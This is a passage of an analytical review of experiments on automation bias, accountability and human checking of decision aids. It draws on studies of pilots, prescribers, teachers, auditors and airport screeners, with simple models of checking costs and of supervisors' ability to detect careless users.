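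Shah and Bliss take this as a sign that accountability protects people from a poor aid. It probably does give some protection, but a gap can also close because people do worse with the better aid. If each of the 52 students worked under only one combination of aid and accountability, each combination had only about 13 students. The students could also have avoided the bad advice by ignoring the aid and searching the scene themselves. That would be reasonable with the worse aid, which was wrong four times in ten, but a poor response to an aid that is nearly always right.

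#### No audience and no clear target

The result for the physicians with sole responsibility is the easiest to explain. Liu and Wu do not describe anyone who would question these physicians afterwards, so they were responsible but had no one to answer to. The statement of responsibility also did not specify whether anyone would judge their reasoning, accuracy or speed. In the five-group experiment, participants were promised an interview and told what it would cover. Part of the effect there may have come from having a clear goal, but the physicians had neither the goal nor the interview. Their result is evidence against only telling people that they are responsible, and it has little bearing on accountability.

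This explanation fits the student recruiters less well, because they expected questions about their reasoning. But they may have imagined something milder than an interview. They worked in a computer room with up to six participants at a time, and nobody told them who would ask the questions or what would happen if they answered badly. All participants filled in questionnaires at the end, and someone who expected to explain their reasoning on a form might not prepare much of a defence.

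Kupfer and colleagues offer a different reason, citing research in which people performed better when responsible for the decision process but not when responsible for the outcome. This does not seem to explain their own result, since the questions they had announced were about reasoning.

#### An instruction that people did not take to heart

The pilots' results suggest that telling people they are accountable fails when they don't feel accountable. The student recruiters' results seem to contradict this. Those told they were responsible scored higher than the basic group on a question about feeling responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not reliably check more.

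But the question was poorly worded. Participants rated how much they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. The researchers had told only one group about that law, so the others had less reason to agree, however responsible they felt. The statement also combined two questions, whether participants had checked the dashboard and why.

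Wilkins found the reverse pattern in an experiment where 40 people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and no authority figure was present. The interview group differed from the rest in how much they shared and in the scores of both player and partner, but not significantly in how accountable they felt. Wilkins measured this feeling by asking how prepared people were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Both a careful player and a careless one who expected easy questions might answer "very prepared".

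The studies conflict on whether people have to feel more accountable before their behaviour changes, and the measures of that feeling are too crude to settle it. Wilkins found no existing measure of accountability in the literature and proposed a new question. An employer who wants to know whether an announcement about accountability has worked would learn more from logs of what people opened than from asking them how accountable they feel.

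#### People who were already checking

Telling people they will be held accountable can't add much if they already expect to be judged. Kupfer and colleagues cite a warning from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that participants in experiments generally expect evaluation, whichever group they are in. Participants in Kupfer and colleagues' basic group behaved as if they expected it. They looked well beyond the first screen and averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

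Wilkins dealt with this by telling the comparison group that nobody was collecting data. The difference between the groups may therefore come as much from the comparison group relaxing as from the other group trying harder. The game also gave participants no automated advice to check, so the study shows that expecting an interview can change how people work with automation, but not that it makes them check advice.

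How much this matters for an employer depends on the workplace. Where nobody looks at the decisions, staff may be more like Wilkins's comparison group, and experiments would understate what accountability could do. Airline pilots are at the other extreme. They face regular flying tests and expect an investigation after any serious event, so one more person asking questions might change little for them. But their habits did not protect them from the false fire warning, so they still made errors that accountability might have prevented.

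#### Checks that are hard to make

Some people may want to check but be unable to. The physicians had only the written case and the AI's reasoning. A physician who did not know the disease could feel fully responsible, reread the case and still have no way to tell which diagnosis was right. In the five-group experiment, by contrast, anyone who looked at the second screen could see what was happening.

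Difficulty does not explain the other two failures, because the student recruiters could find every planted mistake on the dashboard and the pilots had their instruments in front of them. The most likely explanations for the pilots' failure are that they already felt watched or that the announcement did not reach them. The published comparison is not enough to tell which is correct.

#### How long any of it lasts

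Wilkins points out that most experiments on accountability are short and that nobody knows how long the effects last. If people have to hear the announcement again every week, it may not be worth making in some jobs. The sceptics' alternatives have the same weakness. Liu and Wu suspect that physicians who saw the cues every day might tire of them and stop paying attention, but their ten cases were too few to test this.

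## Does more checking catch more of the aid's errors?

Users who check more may not catch more of the aid's errors, although the rival views assume they will. A user can check information that doesn't reveal an error, or see information that does and not believe it.

A doctor whose prescribing software raises no alert about a dangerous drug might never open the drug reference, or might open it at the page for a different drug. She might also read the right page, see the warning, and decide that the software would have raised an alert if it mattered. The patient gets the same harmful prescription in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

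| What goes wrong | Accountability target that might help | What could stop it from helping |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Accuracy, overall performance or reasoning | The user thinks an error too unlikely to look for |
| Looking at the wrong thing | Reasoning, or accuracy with feedback | The supervisor doesn't know what a full check involves, or the feedback never comes |
| Seeing the contrary evidence but discounting it | Reasoning, if the user must say why she believed one source over the other | "The software is usually right" satisfies the supervisor |

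A speed target works against all of these repairs. The only direct evidence that a target helps comes from the flight experiment with five groups, and it applies only to not looking. The rest of the table is a guess about what should work.

### When both sources are in plain view

Skitka's NASA report includes three studies of why people follow wrong advice. Students read scenarios that showed information from the aid and the gauges side by side, so every student saw both. Anyone who still favoured the aid must have been discounting the gauges.

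In one scenario, 70 students imagined piloting an airliner whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. They had to choose which engine to shut down. Each student made 18 such choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so students with no preference would average zero.

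The first group of students averaged 0.01 and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students considered a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and they averaged −0.01. A further 61 considered a nuclear reactor with the same kind of disagreement and averaged 0.04. Skitka concluded that people who followed wrong instructions in the flight task had probably not looked at the gauges. If so, accountability is more likely to help, because getting people to look is easier than changing what they believe.

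The conclusion goes slightly beyond the results. People who lean in opposite directions can still average zero, and in the reactor scenario the students' scores were spread evenly from one extreme to the other. The students also knew exactly how reliable each source was, which users of real aids seldom do. A user who has to guess an aid's reliability might trust it too much.

In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to side with whichever source recommended action over the one that implied nothing was wrong. They chose to shut down the reactor about 68% of the time when the computer recommended it and about 69% when the gauges indicated it. This tendency was stronger when leaving the reactor running could release radioactivity. It disappeared in the car scenario when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

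Aids mostly recommend action, so a user who checks the gauges and sees that they contradict an alarm may still obey the alarm as a precaution. This user is discounting the gauge readings, but not out of trust in computers. An accuracy target that penalizes missed dangers more than false alarms would encourage this behavior.

In Skitka's flight task, students paired with a co-pilot whose job included watching for events made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The co-pilots may not have watched the gauges much, because they also had multiplication problems to solve and people often put in less effort when they share a job.

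### Opening the right page and still missing the error

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, measured how thoroughly participants checked an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. They compared the readings that participants opened with those needed to confirm each diagnosis. Participants often fell short of a full check, and 21% made a commission error by following a wrong diagnosis. Those who made this error had tended to check less, but most participants avoided it, so incomplete checking did not always lead to the error.

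Comparing the information people opened with the information they needed also identifies those who check a lot but check the wrong things. For example, a count of clicks would have overstated how well Kupfer's student recruiters checked, because they responded to a warning about errors partly by opening chatbot transcripts that could not reveal the planted mistakes.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine imaginary patients from a list of drugs, one of which would have harmed the patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients and correctly flagged the harmful drug for another three. For the remaining three, it missed the harmful drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally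 wrong, and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference.

| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the harmful drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a particular safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts therefore left the students much worse off than no alerts at all, despite the instruction to double-check.

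A later article, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used the software's logs to see what the same students had opened. It excluded three cases per student that involved an interruption. When the alerts were wrong, students who had not opened the relevant page made more omission and commission errors. Students who used the reference spent about 34% of their time on it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct.

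The alerts also affected which drugs students checked. About as many students opened the page on the harmful drug when the software flagged it as when there were no alerts, but fewer did when the software flagged a safe drug instead. A false alarm may lead a conscientious person to check the wrong drug.

Yet opening the right page often wasn't enough. With wrong alerts, 46% of the students who opened the page on the harmful drug still prescribed it, and about the same share of those who opened the page on the wrongly flagged drug still left that drug out. With no alerts, 35% of the students who opened the right page still missed the danger, so much of this failure had little to do with the software. Some of these inexperienced prescribers probably did not recognise the problem when they read about it. The extra eleven percentage points with wrong alerts might come from students discounting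 the page because no alert had appeared, or reading it less carefully.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what accountability could have achieved. In the uninterrupted cases, students with wrong alerts prescribed 77% of the harmful drugs. If a target had made everyone open the right page, and everyone had understood it as well as those who opened it voluntarily, that figure would have fallen to 46%. This would have been a large improvement, but only back to about the 47% that students prescribed without alerts.

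Even this may overstate how much opening the page helps, because students chose whether to open it, and those who did may have known or cared more. Students who avoided commission errors also spent about 30% of their time on the reference, compared with 24% for those who made them. A supervisor who counts only page openings would encourage people to open the page and close it again.

The software's design may have made things worse. Students had to give a reason if they overrode an alert, but not if they obeyed it, so leaving out a safe drug took less work than justifying it. Some of the reasons they typed showed that they had checked, such as that the reference listed no interaction. Other reasons were only that the patient regularly took the drug, which doesn't establish that the dose is safe now. A supervisor could tell these apart by reading the reasons, but not from a log of opened pages.

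### Errors that survive a compulsory review

An organisation can try to catch an aid's errors by requiring a person to review every result. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well this works when the mistake is easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They also gave the teachers a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while the others saw one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

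| Average distance from the fair mark after review | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original mark three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Original mark three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The review removed roughly half of the error when the original mark was too low, and less than half when it was too high. Some of the remaining error may be honest disagreement, since a teacher might give partial credit for a wrong answer or expect more for a right one. No group marked the exercise without first seeing the 5, so it is unclear how much seeing it moved the teachers' marks towards 5.

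Calling the marker an AI rather than a colleague made a difference only when the mark was too low. In that case, the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. Both groups had the same list of right and wrong answers, so this looks more like discounting the list than failing to look at it. This result may differ from Skitka's because Skitka told students how reliable each source was, while the teachers had to guess.

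Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible for its decisions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which on average put the human colleague as more able than the AI, whether the mark was too low or too high. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

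The experiment did not vary accountability, and the only reward for finishing was a 50-cent donation to charity. A teacher who expected to defend the mark might have done better. If the school also required her to write down her own mark for each answer before seeing the suggested one, she could compare the two. A rule that someone must "review" each mark requires much less.

Knowing that an aid makes mistakes isn't enough to catch them all either, since someone can notice a few and go on accepting others. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned said after a classification task that they had noticed errors by the AI, but so did 81.6% of those who had not been warned. Participants who accepted more of the AI's biased advice also tended to find it more helpful.

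### What extra checking costs

In the prescribing experiment, the typical student spent 2 minutes 45 seconds on a patient with three drugs listed and 5 minutes 25 seconds on one with eight. Students who used the reference spent roughly a minute on it in both cases, or about 34% of their time with the short list and 20% with the long one, so each drug on the long list got less than half as much checking time. Checking all eight as carefully as the students checked three would have added nearly a minute and a half per patient.

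Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a user believes the check whenever it contradicts the aid, and that rejecting correct advice leads to an error. As in the earlier inequality, p is the chance that the advice is wrong and d is the chance that a check reveals a real error. Let f be the chance that a check wrongly contradicts good advice. Checking reduces the total number of errors only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

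If the aid is wrong 6% of the time (p = 0.06) and the user catches 80% of its errors (d = 0.8), checking improves accuracy only if the user rejects less than about 5% of the correct advice (f). If f is 10%, checking 1,000 pieces of advice catches 48 errors but also makes the user reject 94 correct pieces. More checking would then catch more of the aid's errors and still make the decisions worse. A supervisor would miss this by counting only the errors caught, and would need to measure accuracy across all decisions, which is possible only if somebody eventually finds out which ones were right.

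#### Rejecting good advice

The medical students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases, each time prescribing a harmful drug that the software had warned them about. This under-reliance was much less common than obeying false alarms, but a target that made people suspicious of the alerts could increase it.

If the alerts were wrong for six patients in every hundred and the students behaved as they did in the experiment, they would make about 21 errors per hundred patients, counting both kinds of error in the table. If they ignored the alerts, they would make about 56. Like the flight aid, the software does more good than harm when it is usually right.

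Experienced professionals can also rely too little on an aid. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both see the same suspicious shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. Information the AI lacked, such as the context of the case, did improve the radiologists' performance. This suggests that looking at the same image again may be a poor check on the AI, and the patient's history may be a better one.

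#### Whether accountability makes people distrust an aid

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found a hint that accountability may reduce under-reliance on machines, rather than increase it by making people afraid to follow them. They asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs and recent sales nearby. Some were deciding whether to sell. Others were reporting the value on a loan application, where they could expect a lender to examine it. Each participant then saw an estimate from an algorithm or a human estate agent, always 6% below their own, and could revise theirs.

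When participants saw the algorithm's estimate but weren't told how accurate it usually was, those deciding whether to sell moved an average of 53% of the way towards the estimate, and those applying for a loan moved 72%. When participants were told that 90% of the algorithm's estimates were accurate, the figures were 65% and 70%, so the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 5.

The house had no known true value, so moving towards the algorithm could not be judged right or wrong. The experiment measured reliance, not checking, and the loan applicants felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.44). It found no evidence that accountability makes people rely less on algorithms, but it can't establish whether they rely on them too much.

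A follow-up by Aghazadeh and colleagues with 101 people suggests one reason people rely on the algorithm. When asked for an accurate estimate, 63% of participants chose to consult the human agent, but 54% chose the algorithm when asked for an objective one. The statistical support for this difference was weak, but it fits a familiar worry that people choose what is easiest to defend. A supervisor who tells detectives to be "objective" may be encouraging them to cite the software.

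### When checking less is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers are too quick to call people complacent when they miss an aid's failure. Someone with several instruments to watch can't watch them all constantly. How often they should check each one depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does. A very reliable aid needs few checks, and a person who checks it exactly as often as they should will still miss some of its failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that the person checked too little. To show that, a researcher must first work out how often the person should have checked.

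A standard calculation for inspecting equipment illustrates the point. Suppose a user checks an aid every T hours and each check costs c. Faults occur λ times an hour, and each costs L for every hour it goes unnoticed. A fault lasts on average T/2 hours until the next check, so the total cost per hour is approximately

c/T + λLT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c/λL)

If a check takes one minute of work, an unnoticed fault wastes ten minutes of work an hour, and faults occur once every five hours, the user should check once an hour. If faults occur only once every 500 hours, the best interval is ten hours, and the average fault will go unnoticed for five hours. An investigator who looked only at the fault would see five hours of neglect, although the user had checked at the best interval.

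Bahner, Hüper and Manzey set a full check of every diagnosis as the standard for how much people should check. Their participants fell short of it, but given Moray's argument, that does not by itself prove that they checked less than was sensible. The students in Skitka's flight task are harder to excuse, because glancing at the gauges took almost no effort and 6% of the aid's instructions were wrong.

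The medical students are somewhere in between. Someone who believes alerts are highly accurate has some reason to skip a check that takes many seconds, even after an instruction to double-check. But half the sets of alerts these students received were wrong. A user can respond sensibly to what she believes about an aid and still check far too little because that belief is wrong.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If L includes only the user's own losses, a detective might reasonably decide that checking a match isn't worth an afternoon. The check would be worth much more to the man jailed because of that match. Holding the detective accountable for accuracy makes her bear part of his loss, so checking becomes worthwhile for her in more of the cases where it is worthwhile for him.

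## Judging users when the aid is seldom wrong

Holding a detective accountable for careless identifications works only if someone can tell that she was careless. Carelessness gets harder to detect as the software improves, because a detective who accepts every result makes mistakes only when the software does.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 1% of cases, and a supervisor reviews 50 decisions by someone who never checks it. If the aid's errors are independent, the chance that all 50 decisions are right is

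0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The supervisor will therefore see a perfect record about 60% of the time, and would have to review about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. With an aid that is wrong 6% of the time, like the one in Skitka's flight task, a perfect record on 50 cases would occur only about 4.5% of the time.

The table compares this user with one who checks everything, catches four out of five errors and never rejects good advice.

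| Share of advice that is wrong | Chance of a perfect record on 50 cases, never checking | Chance of a perfect record on 50 cases, always checking | Cases needed for a 95% chance of an error, never checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.5% | 54.7% | 49 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 90.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 2,995 |

A supervisor might start out thinking that a user is as likely to check the aid as not. If the user then has a perfect record with the aid that is wrong 6% of the time, the supervisor could be about 92% sure that the user checks. With the aid that is wrong 1% of the time, the same record would justify only 60% confidence.

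An error is better evidence of whether an employee checks the aid than a perfect record is, but the employee who made it is often a careful one. Suppose 90 of a department's 100 employees always check an aid that is wrong in 1% of cases, and ten never do. After 50 cases each, about nine of the careful employees and four of the careless ones will have made an error. Punishing everyone who made an error would punish about twice as many careful employees as careless ones and miss six of the careless.

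People may still respond to a penalty they seldom receive. But with the earlier values for accuracy accountability, the penalty for a missed error would have to rise from 100 points to more than 250 to make checking worthwhile when the aid is wrong 1% of the time. Most of the people penalized would be careful but unlucky.

As an aid's errors get rarer, fewer wrongful rejections are enough to make a user who checks its advice less accurate than one who accepts everything. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, a user who catches 80% of its errors but rejects 2% of its good advice will make about 22 errors in 1,000 decisions, while a user who accepts everything will make 10.

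Outcome accountability suits people who make hundreds of decisions, provided someone eventually learns the correct answers. A department could also pool its records. Ten detectives with 30 cases each have 300 cases between them. That is enough for one of the aid's errors to surface if nobody is checking its output, but not enough to show which detectives are at fault.

### Whether the user was right to trust the aid

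When an error does come to light, the supervisor still has to decide whether the user was wrong to accept the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge this. Reliance is appropriate under the outcome-graded standard if the user accepts advice that proves correct and rejects advice that proves wrong, and under the strategy-graded standard if the user accepts advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person and rejects it otherwise.

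The outcome grade and the strategy grade can give opposite results, as in the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Suppose the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, which turns out to be wrong. This counts as over-reliance under the outcome grade but as a good decision under the strategy grade. If the same person overruled the AI on a hunch and happened to be right, the decision would be good under the outcome grade and bad under the strategy grade.

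Fok and Weld also imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays. Judged by outcome, a loan officer who accepts the advice both times has behaved appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases when she decided.

Fok and Weld prefer the strategy grade, which is useful when errors are rare because a supervisor can apply it to every decision without waiting for the result. But the grade depends on what information the supervisor uses to work out the expected result. If the supervisor considers only past performance, the right strategy with an aid that is right 99.999% of the time is always to accept its answer, and a user who never looks at the case itself gets full marks. Fok and Weld acknowledge that this policy can't make the person and the AI together better than the AI alone.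 To improve on the AI, the user has to notice something about the particular case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

The strategy grade also compares only the AI with the person, which leaves out the important option of making a check before deciding. A detective who would be right 60% of the time by looking at two photographs might do far better after phoning the suspect's employer. A supervisor who asks only whether the software was more likely to be right than the detective will overlook whether the detective should have phoned.

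### Similar accuracy, different decisions

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decision. In 20 of the experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. This lets researchers distinguish people who kept a correct answer despite bad advice from those who never disagreed with the aid in the first place. An employer could also ask staff for a first answer, but they would then have to do part of the work that the aid was meant to save.

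*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, March 2026) shows that final accuracy can conceal bias. The experiment analysed judgements from 290 people in the UK, who looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

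Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes that a person reports, F is the share of absent themes that the person wrongly reports, and Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means the person demands more evidence. Two invented people, each judging 50 sets with the theme and 50 without, show how c can vary while everything else stays the same.

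| | Real themes reported | Absent themes reported | Correct out of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 35 | 5 | 80 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Less cautious person | 45 | 15 | 80 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

If the two people were judging whether a photograph showed the culprit, the second would accuse three times as many innocent people as the first, though both were equally accurate.

Compared with people who had no AI, those who received only a recommendation had a c 0.19 lower, and those who also received an explanation had a c 0.34 lower. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation differed from the no-AI group by 0.09, which was not statistically reliable. They took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

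The lower thresholds were not necessarily worse, since the unaided group was very cautious to begin with. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people whose knowledge of this kind of puzzle varied, so the finding is weak evidence about detectives or doctors. The experiment did not hold anyone accountable or measure checking.

Overall accuracy did not show the difference in strategy, but a supervisor who counted wrongful accusations and missed culprits separately could have seen it. This supports measuring results in more detail as much as it supports judging the process, although an aid that is wrong 1% of the time would give the supervisor very few errors to sort.

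### Reasons written for the file

Supervisors can hold users accountable for their process even when the aid is seldom wrong, because every decision has a process. But they usually have to judge that process from a written reason, a log entry or the user's own memory. Memory can be sincere but wrong, as it was for the pilots who recalled signs of a fire that never appeared.

Users' recorded reasons are not a much safer basis for judging them. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers could override a serious alert by choosing a reason from a list. In 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". Patients' records showed monitoring in only 43 of these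 cases (35.5%). The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so other prescribers may have followed through more often.

The researchers could detect this because monitoring a patient produces a laboratory order. No such record exists to check a user's claim to have considered the alternatives, which the user can write at any time after the decision.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found even less informative records at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Physicians overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. They selected no reason for 38% of the overrides, and when they typed their own, 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". The software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient, which probably explains much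 of this. Yet two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides from across the alert types and judged 79% appropriate. A supervisor who graded the written reasons might therefore have faulted many appropriate decisions.

Physicians who expected someone to read their reasons for overriding an alert would presumably write better ones. The file would look better, but it would not show that they had thought harder before overriding.

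### Marked down for finding nothing

Supervisors may also fail to judge the process even when they intend to. The evidence comes from auditing, where staff check a company's accounts rather than an aid's advice. They face a similar problem because most of the warning signs they investigate have innocent explanations.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, had supervisors evaluate a staff auditor who had investigated an issue appropriately. Only the result of the investigation varied, and supervisors gave lower ratings when the auditor found no misstatement. Consulting the supervisor along the way improved the auditor's rating but did not effectively remove this bias. According to the International Federation of Accountants' *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I Incentives and Time*, the effect appeared even when the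 evaluators had approved the investigation. Auditors in the field expected their superiors to react this way.

A supervisor who credits only the checks that find errors turns process accountability into outcome accountability without announcing it. In the earlier example, a credit of 3 points for every check was enough to keep a user checking, even though the user lost 2 points by doing each one. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time and checks reveal four out of five errors, only eight checks in 1,000 find one. Crediting only those eight reduces the average credit to 0.024 points per check.

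Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute part of this account. In two experiments with practising auditors, they found the same gap in ratings but concluded that supervisors were rewarding auditors who found a misstatement, not penalising those who didn't. Supervisors also didn't mark down auditors whose fruitless investigations went over budget. If this interpretation is right, a fruitless check neither harms nor helps an employee, and nearly all checks of a reliable aid will be fruitless.

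#### Paying for fruitless checks

Rewarding appropriate checks that find nothing is the natural remedy, but it can backfire. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer. In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience read that they had earlier carried out a justified but costly investigation that found nothing. Half learned that they had received a good evaluation for it. The auditors then reviewed a client whose sales were growing while measures such as customer numbers were falling.

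The auditors with the good evaluation were less likely to act on this warning sign. The evaluation had surprised them, and they didn't want to risk a worse one by checking again. In a second experiment, 36 professionals reacted the same way and 52 graduate students reacted the opposite way, which suggests that auditors learn at work not to expect credit for checks that find nothing. In the third, students who read that their supervisor consistently supported such checks became more likely to investigate. That experiment included no practising auditors, so it is unclear whether consistent support would change people who have already learned not to expect it.

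*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, an earlier working paper on the research, also reports that 26% of the auditors in the first experiment had never detected a material misstatement. A firm that rewarded only discoveries would never have rewarded them, however well they worked. The researchers also surveyed 127 supervisors, who rated a fruitless investigation more highly if they expected their own superiors to reward them for it.

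Changing how supervisors review checks might also help. *A Matter of Perspective* reports an experiment in which an auditor whose appropriate checks had found nothing got higher ratings from supervisors who had first been prompted to take the auditor's point of view. A department could go further and have supervisors rate each check before they learn what it found.

### Logs, planted errors and random samples

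An employer has better ways to judge checking than reading reasons and waiting for errors, though each works only in some jobs.

Logs of what people opened cover every case, including the 99% in which the aid was right. They are better evidence that a user did not check than that she did. If all the relevant evidence is on the system, a user who opened none of it did not check. But a user who opened everything may still have ignored it, like the medical students who opened the page on a harmful drug and prescribed it anyway. Logs also omit checks made outside the system, such as a detective's phone call to an employer. They are most useful when supervisors compare them with what users wrote, as Slight and colleagues compared prescribers' promises with patients' records.

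#### Artificial threats in real baggage

Planting errors addresses the rarity of real ones, because the employer decides how often to plant them and knows the right answer. Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it was artificial.

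Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these artificial threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many each screener must see before the score means anything. They measured this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

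kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The screeners' results followed this formula closely. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 artificial threats per screener, 0.8 required 159, and 0.9 required 357. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the screener.

Screeners' scores on the artificial threats also predicted how well they detected actual prohibited items. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

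Over the four years, screeners came to detect more than 90% of the artificial threats, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. By the last half-year, it took 189 threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images. Some of the images are also easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them, and 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

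A more basic limitation is that the score counts only the threats a screener finds. A screener who flagged every bag would score 100%, just as a user who rejected all of an aid's advice would catch every planted error. An employer would also need to count how often users reject good advice.

The machines at Buser's airport did not detect explosives automatically, so these screeners were not checking an aid. Maguire and Dunn drew up a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration to test planted threats on screeners whose work is much closer to checking an aid, because they judge the alarms of an automated explosives detector.

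An employer who plants errors in an aid should include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the aid miss faults during training later made fewer omission errors than those who had only heard that it might fail, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

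Testing users with planted errors also requires them to make many decisions. At the airport, 2.9% of images contained an artificial threat. At that rate, a recruiter who made 1,000 decisions a month would see 100 planted errors in under four months, while a detective with 50 face matches a year would need almost 70 years. The police would also have to reveal each false match before the detective acted on it, or the test could put an innocent person under investigation.

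#### Sampling what users accepted

When a user has made few decisions, a supervisor can closely examine a random sample of them. The sample has to include advice that the user accepted, because a review of rejected advice alone would never require a user who accepts everything to explain a decision. Research on drug alerts has concentrated on the alerts that prescribers rejected. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies of these overrides. Slight and colleagues also examined only overrides, although prescribers had accepted 40% of the alerts.

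RACmonitor's *AI in Auditing* warns hospitals that a sample based on an AI's flags can leave out whole categories of risk. To find omission errors, the supervisor also needs to sample cases in which the aid reported nothing.

Accepted and rejected advice need separate samples. If a user rejects ten pieces of advice in 1,000, a random sample of 50 will include 0.5 rejections on average. The supervisor could instead examine all ten rejections and 40 of the 990 pieces that the user accepted.

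If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, those 40 cases will probably contain no errors, so the supervisor would learn little from grading them by result. The supervisor would have to redo each check and compare what it would have shown with what the user looked at before deciding. Independent graders can agree reasonably well on such judgements. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of reviewers scored 0.71 on whether overrides were appropriate in Alsaidan's pilot study and 0.84 in Slight's review of patients' records. Both pairs were judging drug alerts and had the patient's record. Graders reviewing a detective's face matches would have less information, and redoing her checks could take them as long as it took her.
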